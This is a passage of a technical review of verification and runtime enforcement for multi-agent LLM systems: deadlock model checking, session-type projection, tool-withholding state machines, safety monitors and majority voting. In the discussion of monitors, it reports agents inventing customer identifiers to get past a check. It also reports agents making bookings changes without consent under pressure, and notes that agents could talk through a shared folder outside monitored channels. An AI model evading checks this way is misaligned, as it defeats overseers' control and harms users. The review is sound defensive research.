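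A single agent doing everything in sequence cost about $0.10 per run and took 304 seconds, while the monitored team cost $0.19 and took 93 seconds. Xia and colleagues do not report how often the single agent finished. That figure would be useful because an agent working alone has no other agent to wait for and cannot deadlock in this way.

### What the checking itself contributed

To isolate the effect of verification, Xia and colleagues ran two versions of the protocol for each of 15 tasks, one that had failed TLC and one that had passed, with the same monitor. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the failed protocols and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the verified ones. The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%.

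This is the best evidence that checking helps. The benefit was larger when tools failed, as one would expect if most of the bugs concern retries. However, the 15 tasks must come from the 18 that needed repair, because the other 30 never had a failed version. If a task's first draft is already correct, checking it does not change the run, though the designer learns that it is correct.

The gain also varied with the type of bug. It was clearest for drafts that had failed because of a deadlock and mixed for those on which TLC had timed out.

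In the task with the developer and the test runner, neither version deadlocked in any of its nine runs, so the circular wait that TLC had found never occurred. The version that failed verification still met only 70.8% of its objectives when two tools failed, while the verified version met all of them. The repairs seem to have helped for some reason other than removing the deadlock. A real deadlock can also go undetected through nine runs, even when three of them have two injected faults.

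### Five philosophers and five forks

Xia and colleagues wrote both their system and the tasks they tested it on. In *DPBench*, an independent test, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play dining philosophers, a deadlock problem. On each turn, a philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, put its forks down, or wait. All five philosophers chose at the same moment, without discussion.

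GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 76.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Players that moved at random deadlocked in only 13.3%. Copies of one model in the same position tend to make the same choice, and if all five take their left fork, nobody can eat. Random players are less likely to all choose the same side.

These rates cover slightly more than deadlock in the strict sense. DPBench counts a run as deadlocked as soon as the philosophers hold all the forks and none holds two, even though one could still put its fork down. It also counts runs in which the philosophers ran out of time.

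Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst.

| Change | Runs | Runs with deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% |
| Memory of the last five turns | 20 | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 20 | 0% |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5% |
| A rule about which fork to take first | 20 | 0% |

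One round of messages achieves little because all the philosophers write at once, so nobody can reply before acting. Three rounds let them respond to one another's plans, but they did what they had announced only 76.2% of the time.

The rule in the last row tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, so one of them gets no fork and a circular wait cannot form. The philosophers ate the same number of meals in all 20 runs, so they probably made the same moves each time. This means that the 20 runs are hardly more informative than one, but also that the agents followed the rule, which verification depends on.

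Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. Their evidence that the protocol matters is strong for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But they go too far in ruling out capability, since they changed the prompt for only one model, and the five models' results ranged from 25% to 90% under identical conditions, though with wide margins of error. Following one rule for 30 turns is much easier than following a protocol with 17 channels while tools are failing. In TraceFix's harder setting, 8.8% of monitored runs still ended in deadlock or livelock.

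Newer models still deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, used a version in which five philosophers act one after another in random order. The prompt included a warning about deadlock but no rule for avoiding it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. The rules also differ from DPBench's, so these rates don't show whether the newer models are better or worse than those tested there.

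In the same experiment, Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in 17% of runs and never ate a meal. It still scored 0.83, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 0.87, because the scoring formula gave a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for eating.

### What a passing protocol can still get wrong

TraceFix would also miss this problem, because it checks no liveness properties. The nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux would pass its deadlock check, since one of them could always send another message. Xia and colleagues left liveness out because some loops are legitimate. A reviewer may reject a paper any number of times, so requiring every run to end would rule out a good protocol. A weaker requirement would avoid this, for instance that the paper gets finished if the reviewer eventually approves it. TLA+ can express such conditions, although checking them takes more work.

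The four properties also leave out many problems with shared data. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same servers. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of some software. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one service. Agent A listed the services before the copy existed, and Agent B copied the faulty version before Agent A had repaired it. Both reported success, but the faulty copy stayed in place, ready to receive real users.

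No agent waited for another, and no two agents changed the same thing. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have had the correct version. Database engineers call the missing property serializability, which means that agents working at the same time produce the same result as they would working one after another in some order.

Locks can keep agents from interfering with each other if each agent locks everything it reads or changes until it finishes. Databases hold such locks for milliseconds, but an agent may hold them for minutes. When Lyu and colleagues tried this on ten workloads, they saw 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the agents were only 4% faster than if they had taken turns. Taking locks in a fixed order prevents deadlock, but an agent that discovers what it needs as it works cannot follow a planned order.

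A model checker can look for such errors if someone writes down the property to check. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds writing a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the old date. Khan described this kind of error in TLA+, and the model checker TLC found an example with two agents and a few operations.

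Locks also do not stop agents from repeating finished work. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) ran a simulation with 32 simple programs in place of language models. With only locks, which kept two programs from doing the same task at the same time but not one after the other, 64% of completed tasks were repeats. A shared record of finished tasks reduced this to zero.

TLC also does not check whether a protocol still suits its task. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) found that every model it tested wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+. In TraceFix, Claude both writes and repairs the protocol, and one way to remove a deadlock is to remove the step that leads to it. Xia and colleagues saw a similar problem when searches took too long. Claude simplified the retries and branches until TLC could finish, and the result sometimes no longer covered everything the original task required. An agent following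 a protocol that passes may also still send a message that customer numbers are integers. TLC cannot detect many of the failure modes in MAST either, such as disobeying the task's requirements.

TLC allows at most three messages to wait in a channel, whereas the real channels have no limit. This may matter less than it seems, because Xia and colleagues say that TLC reports a fourth waiting message as an error. If so, a protocol that passes never has four messages waiting in a channel, and a higher limit would not uncover any new states. Four of the five protocols with the most channels passed again at limits of five and seven. But Xia and colleagues also say that they sometimes lowered the limit to make a slow search finish, which would help only if the limit cut off part of the search. TLC did not finish checking the fifth protocol within five minutes at any of the three limits, although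 every task in their main results passed in under a minute.

The largest gap is that agents can depart from the protocol that TLC checks. TLC verifies each agent's steps in a particular order, but at run time only the prompt specifies that order, and the monitor accepts any send or lock on the list. If both builders are told to take the library first but Builder B takes the type file first, the monitor allows this because Builder B is permitted to use that file. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks in the monitored runs to steps taken out of order. They suggest having the monitor track each agent's position in the protocol, but they have not tested this. Such a monitor would have to leave agents more room to deal with failed tools than the strict mediator did.

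## Protocols that are correct by construction, and agents that must follow them

TraceFix starts with separate instructions for each agent and uses a model checker to search for conflicts between them. A designer can instead write one description of the whole conversation and have a program derive each agent's instructions from it. If the derivation is sound, the instructions are compatible and no search is needed.

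### One script, several parts

Computer scientists call this derivation "projection". In the simplest case, a program keeps only the lines of the global description that involve a given agent. "Builder A sends the type file to Builder B" becomes "send the type file to Builder B" in Builder A's part and "receive the type file from Builder A" in Builder B's part. The line does not appear in the integrator's part.

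This breaks down when an agent has to act on a choice it never hears about. Suppose Builder A decides whether a change to the library needs a full rebuild or a small patch, and tells only Builder B. The integrator must relink the whole program after a rebuild but replace one module after a patch. Since nobody tells it which Builder A chose, its part contains two incompatible instructions and no way to pick between them, and a better model would not help, as with Heng's look-alike histories.

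Such a description is not implementable, meaning that no set of local parts can produce exactly the conversations it allows without getting stuck. Whether a description is implementable can also depend on how messages travel, since queued messages may arrive in an order that instantaneous delivery would rule out. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (2025) identifies a family of delivery systems for which, under certain conditions, a designer can check implementability by studying the simpler case of instantaneous delivery.

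Much of this theory comes from multiparty session types, which Honda, Yoshida and Carbone introduced in 2008. With an ordinary type, a compiler can reject a program that puts text in a variable meant for a number. A session type does the same for a conversation by listing the messages a participant may send or receive next and the kind of data each one carries. The designer writes a global type for the whole conversation and projects it onto each participant, and a type checker compares each participant's program with its part. If every program passes, there are no communication errors or deadlocks, and every message sent eventually reaches its receiver. *What is a Good Projection?* (2026) calls these properties safety, deadlock-freedom and liveness.

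*Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) defines a projection that has no result for some global types. When a participant takes no part in a choice, the method tries to merge what that participant does in each branch into a single part. This can fail. For example, "link everything" does not merge with "replace one module". A failed projection doesn't prove that the protocol is unimplementable, because another algorithm may succeed or a different description of the same behaviour may be projectable.

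Session types require every participant to be a program that a type checker can read, and a language model isn't one. A designer can either remove the model's control over the protocol or enforce the protocol while the model runs.

### Software that runs the protocol

In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak present ZipperGen, a system in which the model does not control the protocol. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. ZipperGen uses a written version with only a few kinds of statement: a message, an action by one agent, a choice and a loop. Any statement can follow any other. Each choice and each loop has an owner, the one agent that makes the decision.

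Ownership solves the integrator's problem. When ZipperGen projects a choice, it adds a message from the owner to every other agent in either branch. The table shows how this changes the example.

| Global description | Builder A's part | Builder B's part | Integrator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder A chooses rebuild or patch | Choose | – | – |
| (Added by projection) | Send the choice to both | Receive the choice | Receive the choice |
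| If rebuild: Builder B recompiles its module and sends it to the integrator, which links everything | – | Recompile, send | Receive, link everything |
| If patch: Builder A sends one module to the integrator, which replaces it | Send | – | Receive, replace |

These extra messages ensure that projection always succeeds. Each decision needs up to *n* − 1 of them in a team of *n* agents, and a loop needs a decision on every round.

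The extra messages also prevent a less obvious failure. In one of Bollig and colleagues' examples, a planner may ask a human reviewer to send a critique to the orchestrator. Meanwhile, an executor carries out the plan and sends the orchestrator the result. If the result arrives before the critique, an orchestrator that handles messages in order of arrival gets stuck. With projection, the planner has already told the orchestrator that a review is under way, so the orchestrator waits for the critique first.

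Their main theorem has two halves. Every run that the global description allows corresponds to a run of the local programs, with the added messages inserted. Conversely, anyone who takes a complete run of the local programs and erases the added messages gets a run that the description allows. So the agents can do everything in the script and nothing else. Freedom from deadlock follows, in this form:

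for every partial run *M* there is a complete run *M*′ that begins with *M*.

The hard part of the proof is handling agents that finish a stage at different times. One agent may start the next stage while another is still working on the previous one, so the proof has to show that the slower agents can always finish without conflicting with what the faster ones have begun. Bollig and colleagues checked the results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

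The proof treats each call to a model as a black box that takes some inputs and returns a value of a declared type. If the type is yes or no, the proof covers both answers, regardless of how the model reached its answer. The theorem assumes that each call returns a value of the right type, that channels deliver every message in the order sent, and that every loop ends.

These conditions matter because deadlock-freedom is defined to mean only that a run *can* finish. The nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux would therefore pass here too if someone wrote it as a loop that Ash owns. A model call that never returns would also block the run, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. In their main example, two models discuss a medical diagnosis until they agree, and a counter in ordinary code limits the number of rounds.

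ZipperGen runs each agent's part as conventional software and calls the model only to carry out an action or make a decision. Unlike in TraceFix, an agent can't take its locks in the wrong order, because it never chooses which step comes next. However, this design resembles the strict mediator in the TraceFix experiments, under which more than half of runs missed at least one objective. Bollig and colleagues don't report a comparable measurement for ZipperGen.

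They did test whether a model can write the global description itself. Each model had to split a short calculation among three calculator agents, ten times, with up to eight attempts each time. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never produced a valid workflow. GPT-4.1 produced one at the first attempt every time, but only six of its ten workflows gave the right answer. The task specified that the whole result should be 0 if the calculation required a division by zero. The other four workflows coordinated the agents correctly but applied this rule only to the division, which gave −10.

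### Withholding the tool

Nobody can script every step of a conversation with a customer, so many agents have to choose their own next action. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that limits what the model can choose from. The designer specifies a state machine for the agent, and on every turn the library gives the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. A refund agent, for instance, starts with one tool, which checks the customer's identity. If the check succeeds, the agent gets a tool for proposing a refund, which a person then approves or rejects. If the model names a tool it wasn't given, the library returns an error without running the tool.

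In an early run, a model treated a result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. Sikaroudi then added a note to the prompt explaining that the list of tools can change.

The library also checks the state machine before any model runs. The agent must be able to reach every state from the start, and some final state from every other state. The library runs a similar check on agents derived from an existing one. If someone extends the refund agent with an "instant refund" tool that leads straight to the refunded state, the library follows both state machines in parallel, finds that the original could reach that state only through the identity check and the approval, and rejects the new agent. The search always ends because both machines are finite.

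All of this concerns the order of one agent's actions, and the experiments used a single agent. Sikaroudi lists projection from a multi-agent protocol as future work. The experiments are based on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to push back the first time ("just do it and stop asking") and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

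| Model | Agent | Runs passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zeros were guaranteed, because the same test for the word "yes" both unlocks the tools and defines a violation. The 29 and the 13 are more informative. Without pressure, the standard agent followed the rule on all 50 tasks with Haiku, so a designer who tested only with polite customers would have concluded that the prompt was enough.

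Enforcement reduced completed tasks slightly, from 112 to 105. The drop could easily be chance (*p* = 0.17), and most of it came from the agent giving up and transferring the customer to a human. The drop disappeared when Sikaroudi added three sentences telling the agent to ask again, but that test also switched the model to GPT-4.1, so the added sentences may not be why.

### Checking messages and actions during a run

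Agents that belong to different companies may not share a script or a library. Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google announced in 2025, lets one agent find another and delegate tasks to it, but it does not govern the content of their negotiations. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose a monitor between the agents that also enforces the negotiation's rules. It checks that each offer has the next turn number, that nobody has moved the deadline, and that no bid reaches a rival bidder before the auction closes. It returns invalid messages to the sender with an error. It delivers valid but odd messages, such as an offer worse for the sender than its last, with a note attached.

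This is one of the few studies of enforcement that used more than one agent. In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. Giving each agent all of its favourite good yields a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations for each combination of model and condition. The table shows the average share of the maximum that successful negotiations reached, with the standard deviation in brackets.

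| Model | Free discussion | Rules in the prompt | Rules and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% (10.2) | 75.8% (15.2) | 78.2% (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% (9.3) | 83.5% (6.6) | 82.8% (5.8) |

The monitor hardly changed the averages. Albayaydh and Zhao's strongest claim is that it made outcomes less variable with both models. The difference is large enough to take seriously for Llama 3.1 8B, but with 30 trials, Llama 4 Scout's fall from 6.6 to 5.8 would often occur by chance. Even when every message was valid, the agents left unclaimed about a fifth of the available value, which no rule about turns or deadlines would recover.

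They also ran a sealed-bid auction with three bidders, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Under these rules, no bidder can do better than by bidding what the item is worth to it. The winning bidder bid that amount in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout but in only one with Llama 3.1 8B, although the right bidder won every time. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the guarantee did not carry over to one of the models. That seems too strong, since the rules guarantee only that bidders can't gain by bidding dishonestly, not that they will bid honestly. In the last task, three agents had to agree on who does which job. They succeeded in one of 24 attempts, and a flaw in the experiment meant that its conditions did not differ as planned.

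*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing rules, which avoids the tedium of writing a new monitor for each one. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and a response. One example applies just before a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model examine its own plan.

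With such rules, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and all the hazardous actions in a set of household tasks, while adding milliseconds of delay. These results depend on people writing suitable rules for the hazards tested. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for household agents, its rules caught 71% of the hazards. Each test involved one agent. Because each rule checks a single event, it could miss a failure like the builders' deadlock, in which each event is harmless on its own.

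Rules like these may also respond too late, for example when a car can no longer brake in time to avoid a collision. A later system, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; earlier called Pro2Guard), estimates the danger in advance. Experts choose a handful of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. The program counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. In the paper's example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, a probability of 17%. The program also adds a small amount to every physically possible transition, so that one missing from the records does not count as impossible.

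These probabilities give the chance that a run stays safe. As an invented example, suppose the stove is on and the agent has left the room. At each step it returns with probability 0.3, stays away with probability 0.6, or exceeds the time limit with probability 0.1. If returning ends the danger, the chance *x* of staying safe satisfies

*x* = 0.3 + 0.6*x*, so *x* = 0.75.

With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor would intervene at once, before anyone had broken a rule.

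In simulated driving, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms. For household agents, prompting the model again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agents completed 80% as many tasks as before. Halting the agents reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but they completed fewer tasks than with prompting. The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, whereas a language model's next action depends on its whole record. The evaluation also covered only single agents, and a state that is safe for one agent alone may be unsafe when another is present.

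### Is a system with a verified protocol safe?

It is tempting to argue that the protocol is verified, so the system is safe. The argument needs four more premises:

1. The formal model describes the system that actually runs.
2. The agents act only as the model allows.
3. The conditions of the proof, or the limits of the search, hold in use.
4. The verified properties exclude the harms that matter.

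A formal model may not describe the real system, partly because plain English is hard to translate accurately into formal language. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated plain English into a formal language for planning problems. Of its translations, 96.1% were valid, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original. The best specially trained model preserved the meaning in 34.2% of cases. GPT-4o is an old model, so current ones may well do better. But when a translation is wrong, a model checker can correctly find no violations of the translated rule even if the system violates the intended one.

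The code can also differ from the design. Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative budgets, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative one. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version. Similarly, the Lean proofs for ZipperGen cover its language but not the Python program that runs it.

Putting a protocol in a prompt is a weak guarantee that an agent will follow it, and adding detail does not always help. In *FASTRIC*, Jin (2025) gave models a three-state tutoring protocol written at four levels of detail and scored how closely they followed it. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored a perfect 1.00 at the three most detailed levels. ChatGPT-5 scored 0.90 at the second most detailed level but 0.39 at the most detailed one. The study tested one agent on one very simple protocol, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason to test a protocol's wording on the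 model that will use it.

Enforcement is more dependable. Dantas and colleagues' Agent-C checks tool calls against rules about their order while the model is generating them. It raised conformance from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a guarantee covers only actions that pass through the enforcing software. If two agents can both write to a folder, they can exchange messages there, outside the monitored official channels.

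Agents may also look for a way round a block. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents invented customer identifiers to get past a check, for example. Dantas and colleagues consider this "verifier tax" the most important finding in the field, but they give the evidence their lowest rating for certainty. Sikaroudi's results on the same benchmark suggest that the tax is avoidable. With tools withheld and no unconfirmed changes, Haiku still passed 105 of 128 runs. The study behind the tax used different rules and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, so it's hard to tell whether the method or the model made the difference. Agent-C, which guides the model to a permitted action when it attempts a forbidden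 one, even raised GPT-5's task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Teams of agents are harder to verify than single agents because their combined states multiply quickly, as with the dining philosophers. Checking a single agent's model takes polynomial time, but checking several composed agents is PSPACE-complete in the size of their descriptions, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking what a group of agents could force to happen is harder still. If the agents remember everything but cannot see one another's internal state, no program can answer all such questions.

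Dantas and colleagues found no general method for verifying each agent separately and inferring that the team is correct. Only two of the 38 studies they surveyed verified multi-agent systems, and both first merged the agents into a single state machine. The survey lists AgentSpec and ProbGuard as not evaluated for more than one agent.

A promising approach is to give each agent a contract that states what it may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return. The reasoning must not be circular, because if each builder guarantees to release its lock as soon as the other has released its own, both can meet their guarantees and still wait forever. With language models, someone must also establish that the agent will meet its guarantee.

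Projection avoids most of this work. Bollig and colleagues proved their theorem once for every workflow in their language, so a new workflow needs no search, and the combined length of the local parts grows at most in proportion to the number of agents times the length of the script. But someone must be able to write the whole script, which may not be possible when the agents come from separate companies. The theorem also covers only what the language can express, so a limit on the team's total spending still needs a counter or a separate proof.

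The properties a protocol guarantees can rule out some harms completely, but not others. In the diagnosis example, the order of messages guarantees that each model gives its initial opinion before seeing the other's. It can't guarantee that either opinion is right, so the two models can agree on the wrong diagnosis and still end their loop as the protocol requires.

Sikaroudi's experiment also shows that a test of the outcome can miss a broken rule. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and τ-bench gave full marks to eight of them because the booking ended up as expected. Checking the rule alone can let a bad outcome through, as Concordat's check for consent would if a user replied "yes, but not that one".

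Builder A's type definition would get past nearly every defence described here, as well as TLC. A designer could add a rule that rejects it, but only if they already knew that some customer numbers contain letters. Otherwise, another agent would have to look at the customer records and work out the definition again.

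## Redundancy: repeating a step and voting on the result

An agent may get the type of customer numbers wrong. To guard against this, a designer can have three agents read the customer records separately and keep the answer that at least two of them give. With this redundancy, two correct agents can outvote one that is wrong.

Dividing work among agents adds no redundancy. When Builder A writes the type file, Builder B writes a module and the integrator links them, only one of the three agents has looked at the customer numbers.

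### Three voters and five

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of three agents, independently of the others, picks the right one with probability *p* = 0.9. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, because any one of the three could be the one that is wrong. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time. With five voters it is right 99.1% of the time. For any odd number *n* of voters,

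P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* voters out of *n*.

When each voter is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. With *p* = 0.4, three voters reach the right answer 35.2% of the time and five voters 31.7%, and adding more voters brings the rate closer to zero.

If there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time but whose wrong answers vary so much that the right answer is still the most common. The result then depends on how often wrong answers match, so, as *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out, you generally can't work out how accurate a vote would have been from a log that records only whether each response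 was right.

### Voting once or at every step

The simplest way to use voting is to run the whole task several times and take the most common final answer, a method known as self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that, with 40 runs per problem, this method raised the score of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that take only a few steps each.

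Where the vote takes place matters a great deal on a longer task. For example, a task might have 100 steps that all have to be right, with a 99% chance of success at each and independent errors.

| Method | Steps carried out | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 100 | 37% |
| Three runs, one vote at the end, all wrong answers the same | 300 | 30% |
| Three runs, one vote at the end, no two wrong answers the same (ties broken at random) | 300 | 45% |
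| Three votes on every step | 300 | 97% |

If agents vote only at the end of a 100-step run, they discard the whole run because of one wrong step, even if the other 99 were right. Voting after every step discards only the wrong step and lets all the voters start the next one from the same corrected position.

Voting only on the final answer can work as well on this task as voting on every step, if wrong answers never match. With 21 runs, at least two are right 99.9% of the time, which is enough for the right answer to win. But this takes 2,100 steps instead of 300, and it becomes impractical as tasks get longer. At 1,000 steps, only about one run in 23,000 gets every step right, while five votes on every step would still give a 99% chance of success.

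### A million moves

Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes an extreme test of this idea. The IT company's AI lab, with the University of Texas at Austin, built a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In an earlier Apple study that Cognizant cites for contrast, reasoning models of the time failed completely beyond about eight disks.

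MAKER gives each move to a new agent, whose prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks, and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, and the next agent starts from there without seeing any earlier reasoning.

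Several agents attempt each move, and ordinary software counts identical answers, so the agents don't need to trust one another's counts. The software keeps collecting answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other, so easy moves need fewer votes than disputed ones.

Before counting votes, MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Its designers had found that about one in 1,000 short responses was wrong, compared with about one in ten responses longer than roughly 700 tokens. In one of the long responses, the agent mistakenly thought it could move a disk that had another on top of it. It then found three legal moves where the strategy should have allowed only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

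The designers first tried to repair badly formatted answers, but repaired answers were more often wrong on the same moves as other votes, and voting can't fix errors that votes share.

### The chance that the right answer wins

Suppose the right answer competes with a single wrong one and each vote is right with probability *p*. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *j* wrong votes, it contains *j* + *k* right ones, and its probability is

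*p*ʲ⁺ᵏ (1 − *p*)ʲ

Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and its probability is

(1 − *p*)ʲ⁺ᵏ *p*ʲ

The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever *j* is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one such counterpart, so the right answer is also (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely to win overall. The race ends sooner or later with probability 1, so the two chances of winning add up to 1, which gives

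P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

MAKER derives the same formula from the gambler's ruin, a problem about two players who bet until one runs out of money. If the wrong votes are spread over several answers, the right answer is more likely to win than the formula predicts.

The whole task succeeds only if the right answer wins at every step, so its chance of success is the chance that the right answer wins at one step, raised to the power of the number of steps. The table shows the result for 1,048,575 steps when each vote is right 99% of the time.

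| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a given step goes wrong | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer, so *k* = 5 would give about the same 99% chance of success on a task 99 times as long. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At this per-vote accuracy, a race to a lead of 4 takes about 4.1 votes on average, and each extra vote of lead adds only about one more. The total number of votes for a task of *s* steps grows in proportion to *s* log *s*.

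Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that voting alone can't do much better. They construct tasks in which a wrong step leaves no later sign of the error, and show that on these tasks any method that only samples answers at each step needs a number of calls that grows in the same way.

The low cost depends on splitting the task into single moves. If each agent made 100 moves before the vote, only 37% of the sequences would be right, and the software would have to collect many more sequences before a lead appeared. In MAKER's cost model, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

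### The full run

MAKER's designers estimated each model's accuracy on a random sample of moves and used the formula to choose *k* and the model. They picked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning, with *k* = 3. By their estimate, this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. A reasoning model would have cost more even if it had never made a mistake, because its higher price per call would have applied to about a million moves.

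The target was a 95% chance of success. According to the formula, a lead of 3 votes is enough for that only if fewer than about 0.36% of votes are wrong, so a model that was right 99% of the time would not have been accurate enough.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It needed at least three votes on each, so it made more than three million model calls. Voting settled almost all moves within the first few rounds, but one took 18 votes. The right move in that case was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some agents read one of the stacks upside down, took disk 14 for its top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. They then wrote the resulting stack in two different ways. The software counted these as two different answers, which split the wrong votes and can only have helped the right answer.

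A single successful run shows that errors after voting were very rare. If they had occurred more often than about once in 350,000 moves, the chance of an error-free run would have been below 5%. But one run can't confirm that the chance of success was 95%.

Cognizant calls this a "multi-agent advantage", by analogy with quantum computing, and claims that no single-agent model can achieve the same result. I think this goes too far, because a short conventional program solves the puzzle perfectly. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites a report that models can write that program even when they fail to write out all the moves. MAKER is interesting because its method might also work on steps that do require a language model, but the puzzle doesn't test this.

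### What makes the puzzle so suitable

The strategy is in the prompt, so an agent never has to plan. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) shows that when an agent has to work out its own strategy and picks whichever action looks best at each step, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Voting would not help if the same action looks best to all the voters.

The steps are also tiny and about equally easy. MAKER's error rate per move hardly changed with the number of disks, so a rate measured on a sample could be trusted for the rest of the run.

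Another advantage is that software can compare the answers exactly, because there is only one right move and the answers are lists of numbers. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) notes that voting only works when answers are easy to extract and put into a standard form, which is already difficult for HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. It is much harder for programs, since two correct versions of Builder B's module will rarely be identical. A language model can judge whether two answers are equivalent, but its mistakes then affect the vote count.

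Finally, the next agent needs only the information in three short lists. But in a software project, it may need to know why an earlier agent chose a certain design, and a description of the current state could easily leave that out.

Few real tasks have all of these features. Cognizant hopes to see such systems in hospitals, factories and government, but acknowledges that MAKER only executes a known plan. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes using the same combination of small steps and voting in business processes, on the assumption that agents make errors independently.

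Many business processes with a million steps don't need MAKER's level of reliability. If agents read a million invoices, an error in one doesn't affect the others. Long chains in which every step follows a fixed rule and depends on the one before it do need that reliability, but conventional software already handles most of them.

The method should be most useful when steps depend on earlier ones and follow a rule but require reading prose. An example might be applying 200 amendments to a contract in order, where the amendments largely determine the new wording and later ones refer to the text as already amended. In tasks less bound by rules, a designer can still use voting for the parts that have a short, definite answer, such as whether customer numbers can contain letters.

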